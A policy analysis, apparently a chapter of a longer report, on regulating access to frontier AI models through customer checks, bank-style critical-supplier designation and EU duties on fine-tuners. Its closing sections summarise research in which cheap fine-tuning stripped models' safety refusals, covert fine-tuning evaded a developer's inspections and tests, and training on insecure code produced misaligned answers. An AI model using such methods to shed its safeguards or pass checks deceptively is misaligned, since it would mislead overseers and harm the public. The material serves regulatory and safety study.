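A developer can check only the customers it deals with, but many companies get their models from a cloud host, which may do very little checking. Amazon's cloud service for AI models, Bedrock, gives accounts with the right permissions access to the models by default, according to AWS's *Request access to models*. Only Anthropic's models require a new customer to describe its intended use first. The customer fills in a form with its name, website and industry, whether the users will be inside or outside the company, and a description of the use in up to 8,192 characters. Access follows immediately, so nobody has time to read the description first. One of Amazon's routes to the same models does not require the form.

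The form also covers every other account in the same Amazon organisation. A reseller that kept its clients' accounts in one organisation could describe its own business once, and none of the clients would have to describe theirs. Both the developer and the host could then be unaware of the dental practice's booking software.

The host may also withhold the content of requests from the developer. Anthropic's (2024) terms for customers using Claude through Google's cloud gave it usage data such as volume, but not what customers sent. The terms required customers to cooperate with reasonable requests for information, so Anthropic could still question a customer, but it would first have needed a reason for suspicion, such as an odd volume of use.

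Access through intermediaries mainly defeats tiers based on the sensitivity of the use, the tools connected to the model and the number of people reached, because the reseller or integrator knows these facts rather than the developer or host. Tiers based on unlocked capabilities work better, because the developer or host can withhold a capability from every account until the account holder specifically requests it.

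The EU register suggests a remedy. Each seller could record its direct customers, with an official code for each, so that the records link the developer to the integrator. Regulators could limit the burden as the EU does, by requiring the deeper entries only for the higher tiers. Resellers would have good reason to refuse to give the developer their records, since it also sells directly and could poach their customers. If they reported to a regulator instead, as European banks do, the developer would never need to see the list.

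### Resold accounts

An honest reseller could fill in a register, but some sellers break the developer's rules and have strong reasons to avoid it. They may open accounts or buy stolen ones, then charge strangers to send requests through them. Anthropic's usage policy forbids unauthorised resale, including services that route requests through consumer subscriptions, and forbids banned customers from returning through another account.

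The trade in resold access has become a practical security problem. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported on 24 November 2026 that it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted cyberattacks since September. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, describes attackers pairing freely available hacking software, originally meant for testing an organisation's defences, with what the NCSC calls "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". The report does not separate attacks that used resold access from those that used downloadable models, so it does not show how many attacks a stricter check on accounts could have prevented.

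Illicit resale defeats any tier based on who the customer is or what it declared, because the buyer gets the tier of whoever opened the account. The damage is greatest in the top tier, where one compromised account at a vetted security company could give a stranger capabilities that the developer withholds from almost everyone. Identity checks make new accounts more expensive, but they do not stop a verified customer from selling its login. Developers can still look for signs of resale in an account's traffic. If a small accountancy firm's account suddenly sends attack code around the clock, in several languages, the firm is probably no longer the only one using it.

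The NCSC also found that the attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses and gained speed and lower costs more than new abilities. Much of the harm it described could therefore come from accounts in an ordinary tier, which would go unchecked under a scheme that checks customers only when they ask for exceptional capabilities. Those accounts need monitoring for abuse even where they do not need identity checks.

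### Models without a customer list

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it cannot know who has downloaded a copy from someone else. A cloud company that runs the model for others could identify its customers, but a company that runs the model on its own hardware has no supplier that could report it.

How much this matters depends on how far downloadable models lag behind the best closed ones. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, found DeepSeek's downloadable V4-Pro comparable on cyber tasks to Anthropic's Opus 4.5, released five months earlier. In its 2025 tests the gap had been six to ten months. Lawfare cites a shorter gap. An outside evaluation found the Chinese model Kimi 2.5 competitive on structured cybersecurity tasks about two months after Opus 4.5 appeared, but weaker at discovering and exploiting vulnerabilities, the ability a regulator would worry about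 most. AISI also warns that its result does not predict whether downloadable models will match the larger jumps that came with Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

So a list of a closed model's customers controls access to its most dangerous abilities for a limited time, perhaps months. That can still help if defenders use the time to repair the weaknesses such a model can find. The list is much less useful against people who plan ahead. The law firm Mishcon de Reya notes in *Anthropic's first year of AI threat intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* that Anthropic can see misuse of only its own models, and that more sophisticated attackers may choose open models or other providers to avoid being watched. Strict checks could also push some harmless customers to these alternatives. The solo developer with the locked form might well turn to a downloadable model, and the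 closed model's developer would then be unable to see the product.

Tiers based on unlocked capabilities and on changes to the model fail almost entirely for downloadable models, since the developer neither controls nor sees what happens to the copies. Tiers based on sensitivity and reach still work, because a product that many people depend on is hard to hide. A regulator looking for the company that sorts patient messages for a thousand clinics could ask the clinics, which know whose software they use even if they don't know which model it runs on.

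## Drawing the line: how regulators designate critical suppliers

Once regulators know which suppliers the banks use, they must decide which ones to oversee directly. EU authorities check each supplier's customer base against published thresholds, then study the suppliers that meet them. In Britain the Treasury judges each supplier without a binding threshold. American regulators can examine a bank's supplier without first declaring it critical.

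### The EU's criteria and thresholds

Under Article 31 of DORA, the EU's three financial supervisory authorities must consider four criteria when deciding whether a supplier is critical: how badly financial services would suffer if the supplier had a large-scale breakdown, how important its customers are to the financial system, whether those customers use it for critical or important functions, and how hard it would be to replace. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1502* (2024) specifies how to measure these criteria.

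The authorities first apply numerical tests and exclude any supplier that fails any of them, then use judgment to assess the rest. The criterion about functions has no numerical test of its own, because the other tests already count only services that support a customer's critical or important functions.

| Criterion | What the authorities count | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Impact on financial services | The share of firms of one type that use the supplier, and those firms' share of the type's total assets | At least 10% on both, for at least one type of firm |
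| Importance of customers (banks) | Systemically important banks that use the supplier | One global bank, or three others, or one other with a score above 3,000 |
| Importance of customers (other firms) | Other firms that national regulators have identified as systemic | One exchange, clearing house, securities depository or trade repository, or three firms of other types |
| Difficulty of replacement | The share of firms of one type that have no alternative with enough capacity, and the share that would find it highly difficult to move | At least 10% on either |

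The types of firm are legal categories such as banks, insurers and payment institutions. A bank is globally systemic if its failure could damage the financial system worldwide, while the "other" systemic banks matter to one country or to the EU. The score measures a bank's importance in its national banking system. The scores of all the banks in a country add up to 10,000, so a bank that scores 3,000 accounts for roughly 30% of that system.

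### One supplier through the EU's test

Harrow, an invented supplier, uses a frontier model to screen payments for fraud. In this simplified example, the EU has 4,000 banks with €40 trillion in assets. Harrow works for 480 small savings banks, all of which treat the screening as part of a critical function. They make up 12% of the banks but hold only €2 trillion, or 5% of the assets. Harrow therefore fails the designation test, although about one bank in eight relies on it.

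Harrow then signs up a global bank with €2.4 trillion in assets. It now serves 481 banks with €4.4 trillion between them, which is 12% of the banks and 11% of the assets. The new customer is also globally systemic. Harrow screens claims payments for three insurers that their national regulators have identified as systemic. Read literally, the regulation requires a supplier to pass every numerical test, so Harrow would fail without those insurers, and a supplier that worked only for banks could never qualify.

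For replacement, the authorities measure the share of all 4,000 banks, not of Harrow's customers. Harrow therefore meets the 10% threshold only if at least 400 of its 481 banks would find it highly difficult to move, or at least 400 have no adequate alternative. If 420 would find it highly difficult, the share is 10.5% and Harrow passes. If 21 of those savings banks had instead graded the move as merely inconvenient, the share would have been just under 10% and Harrow would have failed, unless enough firms of some other type depended on it in the same way.

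The authorities would then ask how much of the banks' work would stop if Harrow did, and whether its customers depend on one another so that trouble at one would spread. They would also consider how many rival suppliers there are and whether Harrow relies on the same few subcontractors for its important services, as a company built on a single frontier model probably does. Harrow would receive a notice and could reply with a reasoned statement before the authorities decided.

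The requirement to reach 10% of both firms and assets can exclude a supplier that serves only a few large firms. Suppose another supplier serves only the 50 largest banks, which hold 60% of all bank assets in this example. Its failure could do far more harm than Harrow's. But 50 banks are 1.25% of the total, so the supplier would not meet the requirement unless it reached both thresholds among some other type of firm.

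### The EU's first list

The authorities drew up the first list with national regulators and published it on 18 November 2025. It has 19 suppliers, whose services, according to ESMA, range from core infrastructure to business and data services. National Technology News' *AWS, Google, Microsoft and others considered ‘critical’ tech providers to financial sector* lists among them the European arms of Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft, IBM, Bloomberg, the London Stock Exchange Group, the telecoms company Orange and Tata Consultancy Services. No company on the list has frontier models as its main business. The law firm HSF Kramer still gave the EU's figure as 19 in July 2026.

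If a supplier belongs to a corporate group, the authorities assess the whole group, so the supplier cannot avoid a threshold by dividing its customers among subsidiaries. Controlling the parent company may be harder. *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list* (Clancy and Pielichata, 2026) reports doubts that listing some EU subsidiaries will give regulators much control over the cloud providers behind them. A frontier developer based in California would raise the same problem.

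### The British test

The British Treasury has far more freedom. It may designate a supplier only if, in its opinion, a failure or disruption could "threaten the stability of, or confidence in, the UK financial system". HM Treasury's *Critical Third Parties Approach to Designation* (2024) explains that the Treasury must by law consider how material the supplier's services are to essential activities, and the number and type of firms that use them. The law sets no minimum number of firms. The Treasury could designate Harrow while it still served only savings banks, or it could decide that a day without fraud screening would not threaten confidence in the financial system, so Harrow could not know in advance whether it would be designated.

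The process normally starts with a recommendation from the Bank of England, the PRA and the FCA. If the Treasury sees merit in the recommendation, it writes to the supplier and usually allows three months for written comments. It must consult the regulators and may also ask other departments. It expects to decide within another three months, so a case should take about six months from the recommendation. The regulations that designate a supplier are public, but Parliament does not debate or approve them. The Treasury can also designate a supplier without a recommendation, and it can remove the designation if the supplier no longer poses a systemic risk.

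This system took years to set up. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which looks for threats to the financial system as a whole, began monitoring the risk in 2017. In 2021 it concluded that dependence on a few cloud companies could threaten stability without more direct oversight. Parliament gave the Treasury the power to designate suppliers in the Financial Services and Markets Act 2023. According to the FCA's *Critical third parties strengthening UK financial services*, the regulators published final rules on 12 November 2024 and brought them into force on 1 January 2025. For the next eighteen months, the rules applied to no one because no supplier had been designated.

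On 10 July 2026 the Treasury announced the first four designations, which took effect on 13 July. HM Treasury's *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers* names the suppliers as Microsoft Ireland Operations Limited, Google Cloud EMEA Limited, Amazon Web Services EMEA SARL and Oracle Corporation UK Limited. HSF Kramer's *HM Treasury makes first designations under UK CTP regime* (2026) reports that the Treasury told MPs these were the largest cloud suppliers to British finance. The Treasury added that designation "does not imply any judgement on the quality, security or reliability" of a supplier's services.

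On 17 November 2026, the Treasury designated five more firms as critical third parties, namely BlackRock Financial Management, Bloomberg, Bottomline Technologies, Broadridge Financial Solutions and Form3 (Wraight, 2026, *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*). BlackRock sells Aladdin, an investment management platform that other financial institutions run on, and Form3 moves payments for banks. The law sets no maximum, but the Treasury expects the total, now nine, to remain small.

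Britain and the EU use different methods, but Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Bloomberg are on both lists. Any sensible method would probably have identified the big cloud companies, so the lists are little help in judging which method handles borderline suppliers better.

### The argument over AI providers

FIN's *Treasury responds to criticism over delays in designating critical third parties* reports that members of Parliament criticised the Treasury at a hearing in November 2025 for delays in designating suppliers, particularly cloud companies. The minister, Lucy Rigby, said the first designations would come within a year, but that the Treasury could not start its own process until the regulators had made recommendations.

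In January 2026 the Treasury Committee's *Artificial intelligence in financial services* recommended that the Treasury designate the major AI and cloud providers by the end of the year. The committee could not see why the Treasury had been so slow to use a power it had held for over a year. Computer Weekly reported that the committee also thought financial regulators were taking a "wait-and-see approach" to AI and leaving the public exposed to serious harm.

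The regulators disputed the charge. In *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, Breeden (2026), the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, said that an AI provider could be designated if a failure of its services would endanger financial stability. The evidence suggested that firms had not yet adopted generative or agentic AI in a way that would create systemic risk, but Breeden warned that this could change quickly. The Treasury replied that it was gathering evidence and expected to make its first decisions in 2026, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *TSC publishes regulator responses to its report on AI in financial services* (2026). The Treasury also said that existing rules already required firms to manage the risks of AI. Meg Hillier, the committee's chair, was "perplexed at the apparent inertia shown by the Treasury".

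The Treasury met the committee's deadline for cloud companies but has not designated a company that mainly develops frontier models. Hillier welcomed the July designations and said there might come a time to consider "designating specific AI firms".

The two sides were partly arguing about different things. The committee named a kind of company, the major AI provider, whereas designation under the law depends on what would happen if a particular supplier failed. If every large bank used the same model to summarise meetings and it went down for a week, staff would have to take notes, and the Treasury would struggle to justify designating the supplier. If the same model approved payments, designation would be easy to justify. On the evidence Breeden described, the Treasury's caution about AI developers was reasonable in April.

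The committee has the stronger argument about timing. The Mills Review, an independent study commissioned by the FCA, expects much of the critical infrastructure of British finance to run on AI by 2030, as HSF Kramer notes. Regulators need time to collect evidence before the Treasury's six months begin. If they wait until banks cannot work without a particular developer, the banks will be exposed for a year or so while the paperwork proceeds.

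When the Treasury Committee asked AI providers for their views, the biggest said they expected to be designated and supported the regime, though they warned against duplicating existing oversight. Some smaller providers, and some that do not focus on finance, did not expect designation, according to Radmore's *AI providers respond to Treasury Committee*. Not focusing on finance is a weak reason, because a general-purpose model can become important to banks, for example as part of a payment system, even if its provider has no financial strategy.

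### Models sold through a designated cloud

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic is on the British or the EU list. Google also develops frontier models, but the British designation applies to its cloud subsidiary. Many banks use models through a designated cloud provider, however, so regulators may already oversee part of the service.

Outsiders cannot easily tell how much of a designated company the regulators oversee. HM Treasury designates the whole company, but the regulators oversee only the services that matter to the financial system. The Treasury writes to the company to say which services it considers material, and the regulators review that selection from time to time. Amazon's designation therefore does not show whether the regulators oversee a model-hosting service such as Bedrock.

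Even if the designation covers Bedrock, Amazon would be the company answering to regulators for it. Amazon can add servers and prepare for an outage, but it cannot repair a flaw in a model that Anthropic trained. A bank that bought the same model directly from Anthropic would have no designated supplier on that route, though it would face the same problem if the model failed.

Under the EU's rules, the authorities could designate the developer itself. The European Commission wants them to assess subcontractors as well as direct suppliers and to designate any that qualify. A developer might pass the thresholds because Harrow and dozens of other suppliers built on its model, even if no bank had signed a contract with it. But the count would omit the developer wherever banks left subcontractors out of their registers.

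### Examination without designation in the United States

The Bank Service Company Act of 1962 gives regulators the power to examine certain outsourced work as though the bank did it itself, but it has no list of critical suppliers. The law mentions sorting cheques and deposits, calculating interest, preparing statements, and other bookkeeping, accounting and similar functions, which regulators have long taken to include data processing and online banking. A bank must notify its regulator within 30 days of signing the contract or starting the service, whichever comes first.

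An American regulator could therefore examine a company like Harrow even if it had only one small customer, provided that fraud screening counted as a covered service. The regulator would not have to show that a failure could threaten the financial system, and Harrow would have no designation to appeal and no comment period. Coverage depends on the work a supplier does for a bank, so the law may cover a tiny bookkeeping firm but not a large AI developer with no bank customers.

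Examiners cannot visit every supplier, so they still have to choose among them. Their 2012 guidelines set up joint examinations for suppliers that process essential applications for many banks overseen by more than one agency. Much as in the British test, but on a smaller scale, officials judge which suppliers matter most. The suppliers they choose are examined but are not given a legal status.

The agencies made a similar choice in their September 2026 statement on core providers, selecting these suppliers by line of business. Community banks have little power over them, so it makes sense for an examiner with legal powers to question the suppliers instead. The statement does not address an AI developer whose model those banks use, unless the model reaches them inside a core provider's product.

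### Thresholds and judgment compared

The EU's published thresholds only partly let a supplier predict whether it will be designated. Harrow knows how many banks it serves and can look up their assets, but it does not know which of them have labelled its service as supporting a critical function, or how many have graded it as hard to replace. A large cloud company can be fairly sure that it will pass the numerical tests, but a supplier near the line has to guess. If it passes, it still faces the regulators' judgment in the second step.

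Under the British test, even the largest suppliers had to wait to learn whether they would be designated, though probably few were surprised. The Treasury reduces this uncertainty somewhat by talking to a supplier before it decides. The supplier can also use these talks to argue against designation, and a company with good lawyers will make better use of the three months than a small one.

A supplier can aim for 9% of a market if 10% has consequences, though few companies turn customers away to escape oversight. The test is more vulnerable to how banks label their functions. Labelling a function critical brings a bank extra work on audits, contracts and exit plans, so banks have reasons to use the label sparingly even if they don't intend to help the supplier. If 82 of Harrow's 481 customers decided that fraud screening supported an important function but wasn't essential to it, and so did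 not label it critical, Harrow would fall below 10% of banks.

The British test has no threshold for a supplier to stay under. But the Treasury designates individual legal entities, so a supplier could in theory escape designation by moving its bank contracts to a sister company. The Treasury could then designate the sister by repeating the process. The EU assesses a group's companies together, which is a better safeguard against this, and the UK could do something similar without adding thresholds.

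The EU's thresholds sped up designation less than one might expect. The EU published its first list 35 months after adopting DORA in December 2022, and Britain made its first designations about 36 months after passing its law. The EU looks faster only if the count starts when its rules began to apply, in January 2025, because it then took ten months against Britain's eighteen. The EU had spent part of the earlier period writing the thresholds, and the authorities could not apply them until firms had sent in their registers.

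Designating suppliers by judgment may be quicker after the first round. The Treasury designated five more suppliers four months after the first four. The EU updates its list once a year, and the authorities may use data from as far back as the end of the previous year. That delay matters little for cloud companies, whose market shares change slowly, but a new AI model can spread through hundreds of firms in less time. From March 2027, firms' reports on their material arrangements should also help the British regulators find candidates for designation.

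American regulators spend no time designating suppliers, and there is no threshold for a supplier to game. But their oversight is less predictable, because a supplier may hear nothing for years and then receive a visit. With a public list, banks and their customers also know that somebody is checking the supplier, which they cannot learn from a confidential examination.

### Lines for downstream AI companies

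Harrow is a downstream company because it builds on another company's model, so the banking regimes can already reach some AI integrators, provided they serve enough financial firms. Regulators outside finance could copy the EU's method almost directly to find the integrators their sectors depend on. A health regulator, for example, might designate any company that sorts patient messages for at least 10% of a country's clinics. Health regulators know how many clinics exist because they license them. Nobody has a comparable total for recipe apps or online shops, so percentages would work mainly in licensed sectors.

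Percentage thresholds don't help against misuse, because a three-person company with access to attack code has no meaningful share of any market. Yes-or-no conditions would work better. A company could enter a higher tier if the model's developer had lifted restrictions on dangerous capabilities for it, or if it let a model change other people's systems without a person's approval. The company would know in advance whether it met a condition.

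As in the banking tests of importance, meeting one condition should be enough to trigger a closer look. If a company had to meet every numerical test, as under the EU's rules, small companies with dangerous access would be exempt. The EU's second step, an official's review, is worth keeping. If a university had access to attack code for a supervised course, an official could put it in a lower tier after reading how the course works.

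Companies can also game yes-or-no conditions. An integrator could add a button that a tired employee presses 500 times a day and call it human approval. The conditions also go out of date as downloadable models catch up with closed ones, so the regulator would need to revise the list of capabilities every few months. A rule that requires new legislation for each change would always be behind.

Designating companies one by one, as the Treasury does, would suit a handful of large integrators but would not work for misuse, partly because there would be too many companies to designate. Britain designated nine suppliers in roughly the first 22 months of its regime. At that rate, designating 100 downstream companies would take about 20 years. A regulator would presumably get faster with practice, but a small company could still open an account, cause harm and close down before the usual three-month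 comment period ended.

Publishing the names is another problem. Banks benefit from knowing which cloud companies the Treasury has designated, but a public list of every company with access to attack code would be most useful to people looking for logins to steal, so a regulator would have to keep it confidential. The Treasury reassured companies that designation implies nothing about their security. A regulator could not easily say the same about this list, since companies would be on it because their security mattered, and their customers might read that as an accusation.

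The American approach could cover the companies that the conditions miss. A law could let a regulator examine any business's use of a frontier model, whatever its tier, if there were signs of abuse. The supplier of the bank's chat assistant would have met neither condition, since nobody had lifted a restriction for it and its assistant only answered questions and filed disputes, but an examiner could still have looked into it once the phishing messages appeared. Bank examiners have a big advantage, however, because they already visit the banks and know whom to ask about suppliers. An AI regulator would have to rely on developers, hosts and victims to report trouble.

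## Deciding when a fine-tuner takes on a developer's duties

A bank mostly uses a supplier's product as it comes. It can choose settings and connect its core provider's software to other systems, but it does not rewrite the software and sell the result. A fine-tuner does something close to that with a model, and its version may do things the developer never tested. A regulator therefore has to decide whether the developer, the fine-tuner or both should be responsible for that version.

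Aviation is a closer comparison than banking. A company needs its own approval to make a major change to another manufacturer's certified aircraft design. Williams and colleagues use aircraft modifications as one of their case studies. The EU has taken a similar approach to AI models, but very few fine-tuners reach its threshold.

### The EU's one-third rule

The AI Act places duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose AI model, normally its developer. A company can create a new model by modifying an existing one, but the Act does not specify who must then comply, as *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), a briefing by the law firm Orrick, explains. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (18 July 2025), a company that modifies a model becomes a provider only if it significantly changes the model's generality,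 capabilities or systemic risk.

The European Commission (2025) uses computing power as an indicator of such a change. Fine-tuning crosses the threshold if it uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original model. The threshold is relative because training a larger model on the same data takes more computing power. A fixed threshold would therefore catch modest changes to large models and miss drastic changes to small ones.

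Tern, an invented model, has 200 billion weights, and its developer used 3×10^25 operations to train it. The threshold is a third of that, or 10^25 operations. The supplier of the bank's chat assistant fine-tunes Tern on 800,000 old conversations of about 1,000 tokens each. Tokens are the pieces of text a model processes, each a little shorter than a word. Training takes roughly six operations per weight for each token, so the supplier uses about 10^21 operations, or one ten-thousandth of the threshold.

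The size of the model cancels out of this comparison, so the rule in effect compares amounts of training data. By the same arithmetic, Tern's developer trained it on about 25 trillion tokens, so the supplier would have to train on more than 8 trillion to become a provider. Hardly any company other than a developer has that much text.

If a fine-tuner does not know how much computing power the developer used and cannot estimate it, the Commission uses a third of a legal threshold instead. EU law presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations is among the most capable and poses "systemic risk", meaning that it could do harm on a large scale, and its provider has extra duties. For a model in that class, the substitute is about 3.3×10^24 operations. For any other general-purpose model, it is about 3.3×10^22, a third of the 10^23 operations above which the Commission generally considers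 a model general-purpose.

Oddly, this fallback can make a developer's secrecy tighten the rule for its customers. If Tern's developer kept its training figures secret and nobody could estimate them, a fine-tuner that used 5×10^24 operations would be a provider, though it would be well under the threshold if the figures were known. The supplier of the bank's assistant would be exempt either way, because its 10^21 operations are about 1/3,300 of the fallback threshold for Tern.

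The fallback for the most capable models is close to the line in the 2025 consultation draft, which the law firm Mason Hayes & Curran puts at roughly 3×10^24 operations. It also depends on the 10^25-operation threshold, which looks outdated. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models would probably pass that threshold within months and that the Commission had not committed to updating it. If the Commission raised the threshold tenfold, the fallback would also rise tenfold, and even fewer fine-tuners would reach it.

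### Duties above the line, and the rule's status in 2026

A fine-tuner that crosses the threshold takes on a provider's duties, but mostly for its own changes. It must document the modification and the new training data, publish a summary of that data and adopt a copyright policy for it. A fine-tuner based outside the EU must also appoint a representative in the EU.

The duties are heavier if the original model poses systemic risk, because the European Commission presumes that the modified model does too. The fine-tuner must notify the Commission, within two weeks according to the Commission's *General FAQ*. It must also evaluate the model, try to reduce any systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. These duties would overwhelm a small software company, but such a company could not pay for 10^25 operations.

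The position is less clear for hosted fine-tuning, in which the customer uploads examples and the training runs on the developer's computers. The Commission would decide case by case who had modified the model, and it says control over the weights may be an important factor. The developer normally keeps the weights, so the customer might never become a provider, however much training it paid for.

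The Commission will base its enforcement on the guidelines, although they are not legally binding. Only the EU's Court of Justice can give a final interpretation of the Act. The Commission's powers over model providers took effect on 2 August 2026. According to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026), these powers include evaluating models, restricting access to them and fining providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million. The EU delayed the Act's rules on high-risk AI systems in July, but Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) lists no such delay for model providers.

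Formal action against a fine-tuner is probably some way off. The AI Office, which enforces these rules for the Commission, has mostly held technical discussions with companies and expects to use its formal powers when those fail, according to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*. In November 2026 it was dealing with developers, and *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about recent safety incidents.

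Companies still struggle to apply the rule because the one-third figure is only an indicator. The test is whether a company has significantly changed the model, which it could do with far less computing power. Endal, Vcric and colleagues (2025), in *Modifying AI Under the EU AI Act*, describe an IT company that sold chatbots based on OpenAI's GPT-4. It had only written instructions for the model and connected it to clients' documents, yet it was unsure whether it had become a model provider. It concluded that it had not but kept technical records anyway, which Endal and colleagues present as the cautious approach. A bolder company would assume it had none of a provider's duties unless it had clearly altered the model's behaviour or risk, and would need a stronger defence if the Commission disagreed.

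Timing is also a problem. Developers have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance. Endal and colleagues ask how a company that substantially modifies one of those models can meet its own duties while the original developer is still exempt. The company would have to add its records to documentation that might not exist yet.

### What small fine-tunes can do

A fine-tune far below the EU's line can undo a model's safeguards. Qi and colleagues, in *Fine-Tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), trained OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo through its API on ten examples designed to weaken its refusals. The training cost less than 20 cents, and the model then complied with nearly any harmful instruction. When they instead used a public dataset with no harmful purpose, the share of harmful requests that drew a seriously harmful answer still rose from roughly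 one in twenty to nearly one in three.

That second result matters more for tiering because it shows how the supplier of the bank's assistant could have weakened the model's refusals by fine-tuning it only on routine conversations about fees.

The same is true of models that anyone can download. In *BadLlama* (2023), Gade and colleagues removed the safety training from a version of Meta's Llama 2 for less than $200 and kept its general abilities largely intact. A developer's checks can also fail to catch harmful fine-tuning. In 2024, Halawi and colleagues covertly fine-tuned GPT-4 through OpenAI's API to act on harmful instructions. They reported that the model did so 99% of the time and that neither inspection of the training data nor standard safety tests exposed the change.

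Fine-tuning can also change behaviour unrelated to the training data. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote insecure code without telling the user. They then asked the model open questions unrelated to programming. On a selected set of these, about 20% of its answers were misaligned, such as dangerous advice or praise for AI ruling over humans, while the original model gave no such answers. The effect disappeared when the user in the examples asked for the same code for a security class. If each example had been 500 tokens long, the same training on Tern would have taken less than 4×10^18 operations, nearly three million times below the one-third line.

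All of these models are now obsolete, and developers may catch more such changes today, so the exact percentages are weak evidence about current products. But a threshold based on computing power rests on the assumption that a small amount of training makes only a small difference, and these experiments are counterexamples.

Small modifications can also make a model more capable. Williams and colleagues summarise work by Davidson and colleagues (2023) on ways of improving a finished model, such as fine-tuning it or giving it tools. To get the same benchmark improvement from the original training, the developer would have needed more than five times as much computing power for most of the techniques, and more than twenty times as much for many. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% of the original training, whereas the EU's threshold is 33%.

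The evidence of harm outside the laboratory is much thinner. Williams and colleagues call verifiable examples of damage by downstream modifiers "surprisingly scarce". They suggest this is partly because it is hard to prove that a modification caused the damage, and because journalists rarely ask whether somebody had modified the model. That explanation is reasonable, but so is the conclusion that most fine-tunes are harmless and that a regulator should not demand much from most fine-tuners.

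### Duties on fine-tuners, on developers, or neither

Williams and colleagues weigh three ways of dealing with this. One is for a regulator to put duties directly on companies that modify models, such as requiring them to register, test the new version, replace weakened safeguards and report incidents. If a company made a model dangerous, the regulator could then act against it without waiting for the developer to act. Well-meaning companies would know what to do, and a simple register would show regulators who was modifying which models.

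The drawback is the number of companies this would cover. Microsoft's service for OpenAI models, which allows modifications, grew from about 1,000 client organisations to 18,000 during 2023. Many fine-tuners are small, and some would leave the market or ignore the rules. Others would try to comply without the access they need to judge the model.

The alternative is to make developers limit what others can do to their models. A developer could screen customers, restrict the amount or kind of training, monitor the results and leave a safety margin in its own tests for changes that customers might make. There are few developers, and several already do some of this. But a regulator would have no direct power over the fine-tuner. Williams and colleagues also warn that a developer could set up a subsidiary to do the training that the rules forbid the parent to do. Out of caution, developers might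 also ban fine-tuning altogether or keep customers' data for longer. Most of these measures fail once a developer has published the weights.

Lawmakers could also leave the rules as they are and rely on voluntary guidance and tort law, which lets people sue over harm caused by carelessness. Tort law can deal with dangers that nobody foresaw, and it costs careful companies little. But it only works after the harm, and a victim would struggle to show which company in the chain had been careless. A person who lost money to the phishing messages from the bank's chat window would have to trace them to the window, then to the supplier, and then to a training run.

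Williams and colleagues recommend issuing guidance now and placing duties on developers whenever governments regulate them. They say regulators should then watch for harm from modified models and add narrow duties on fine-tuners if that harm accumulates. This order makes sense for hosted fine-tuning, since the developer runs the training and can inspect the result. It is weaker for downloadable models, because regulators would be waiting for evidence that Williams and colleagues themselves say is hard to find.

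### How a weak rule could lower safety

A weak safety requirement on fine-tuners alone could also make the finished product less safe, according to *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025). The paper uses a mathematical model of a game between a regulator, a company that creates a general-purpose AI model, and fine-tuners who adapt it to particular uses. It assumes that two quantities, safety and performance, describe the technology. The creator sets the starting level of each, and a fine-tuner then refines them. The two divide the revenue according to a bargain they strike beforehand. The result held across a wide range of settings.

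An example with invented scores shows how this can happen. Without any rule, the developer brings a model to a safety level of 6 and a specialist adds 2, so the product reaches 8. The developer does not do less safety work because the specialist would not make up the difference, and a less safe product would earn less. Suppose the regulator now requires the specialist's product to reach 7. The developer can stop at 4 because the specialist must by law add the other 3. The product complies with the rule and the developer saves money, but safety falls from 8 to 7.

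The regulator could have prevented this particular problem by requiring 9, or by setting a rule that also bound the developer. Laufer and colleagues find that suitable standards for both sides can improve both safety and performance, because each side can then count on the other to do its part.

The result assumes that both companies want a product that sells and that buyers care about safety enough for it to affect revenue. These assumptions fit the bank's assistant fairly well, at least for errors the bank would notice. They do not fit someone who removes a model's refusals in order to commit fraud, since that person wants less safety and would ignore the requirement. Buyers are also unlikely to pay for protection against harm to strangers, so the developer may have had little commercial reason to reach 6.

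The EU avoids the worst version of the problem because developers have their own duties, which are heavier than most fine-tuners' duties. The danger would be greater in a country that regulated uses of AI but not developers. Ball and Ramakrishnan objected to use-based rules because of the cost to adopters, and the game gives a reason to worry that such rules could also reduce safety.

### Computing power, safeguards and capabilities as triggers

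Williams and colleagues want any criterion for regulating fine-tuners to track risk, be easy to measure and hard to game, and not cover too many companies. None of the obvious criteria meets all these requirements, and each works differently depending on whether the developer hosts the fine-tuning.

| Trigger | Hosted fine-tuning | Downloadable model |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power | The developer has the exact figure, but it is a poor guide to risk | The regulator depends on the fine-tuner's own figure |
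| Safeguards removed | The developer can test each version before the customer uses it | The regulator can test versions that companies publish or sell, but not private copies |
| Capability gained | The developer can test for dangerous skills, at some expense | Few fine-tuners can run such tests themselves |

Computing power is the best of the three triggers at leaving harmless companies alone. It also suits the important case of a well-funded company that downloads a model and trains it so heavily that it has in effect built a new one, but it is a poor trigger for smaller changes. CERRE (2025), a think tank on regulation in Europe, points out that many companies now combine several models or build on other models' outputs. A rule that compares one training run with one original model does not fit these practices. Verification is another weakness. An open letter that Uuk summarises complains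 that the most demanding EU duties depend on providers' own declarations, and asks the EU to build the capacity to check claims about computing power.

A trigger based on safeguards is closer to the harm. A tester can give the model the same prohibited requests before and after fine-tuning and count the refusals. If Tern refused 98% of them before the supplier's training and 70% after, the developer could hold back the new version until somebody repaired it. This test would probably have caught the bank's assistant before any stranger found the chat window. It would still miss some unsafe models. The covertly trained GPT-4 passed safety tests, and Betley and colleagues' model still refused most openly harmful requests, so a refusal count would have made that model look much safer than it was.

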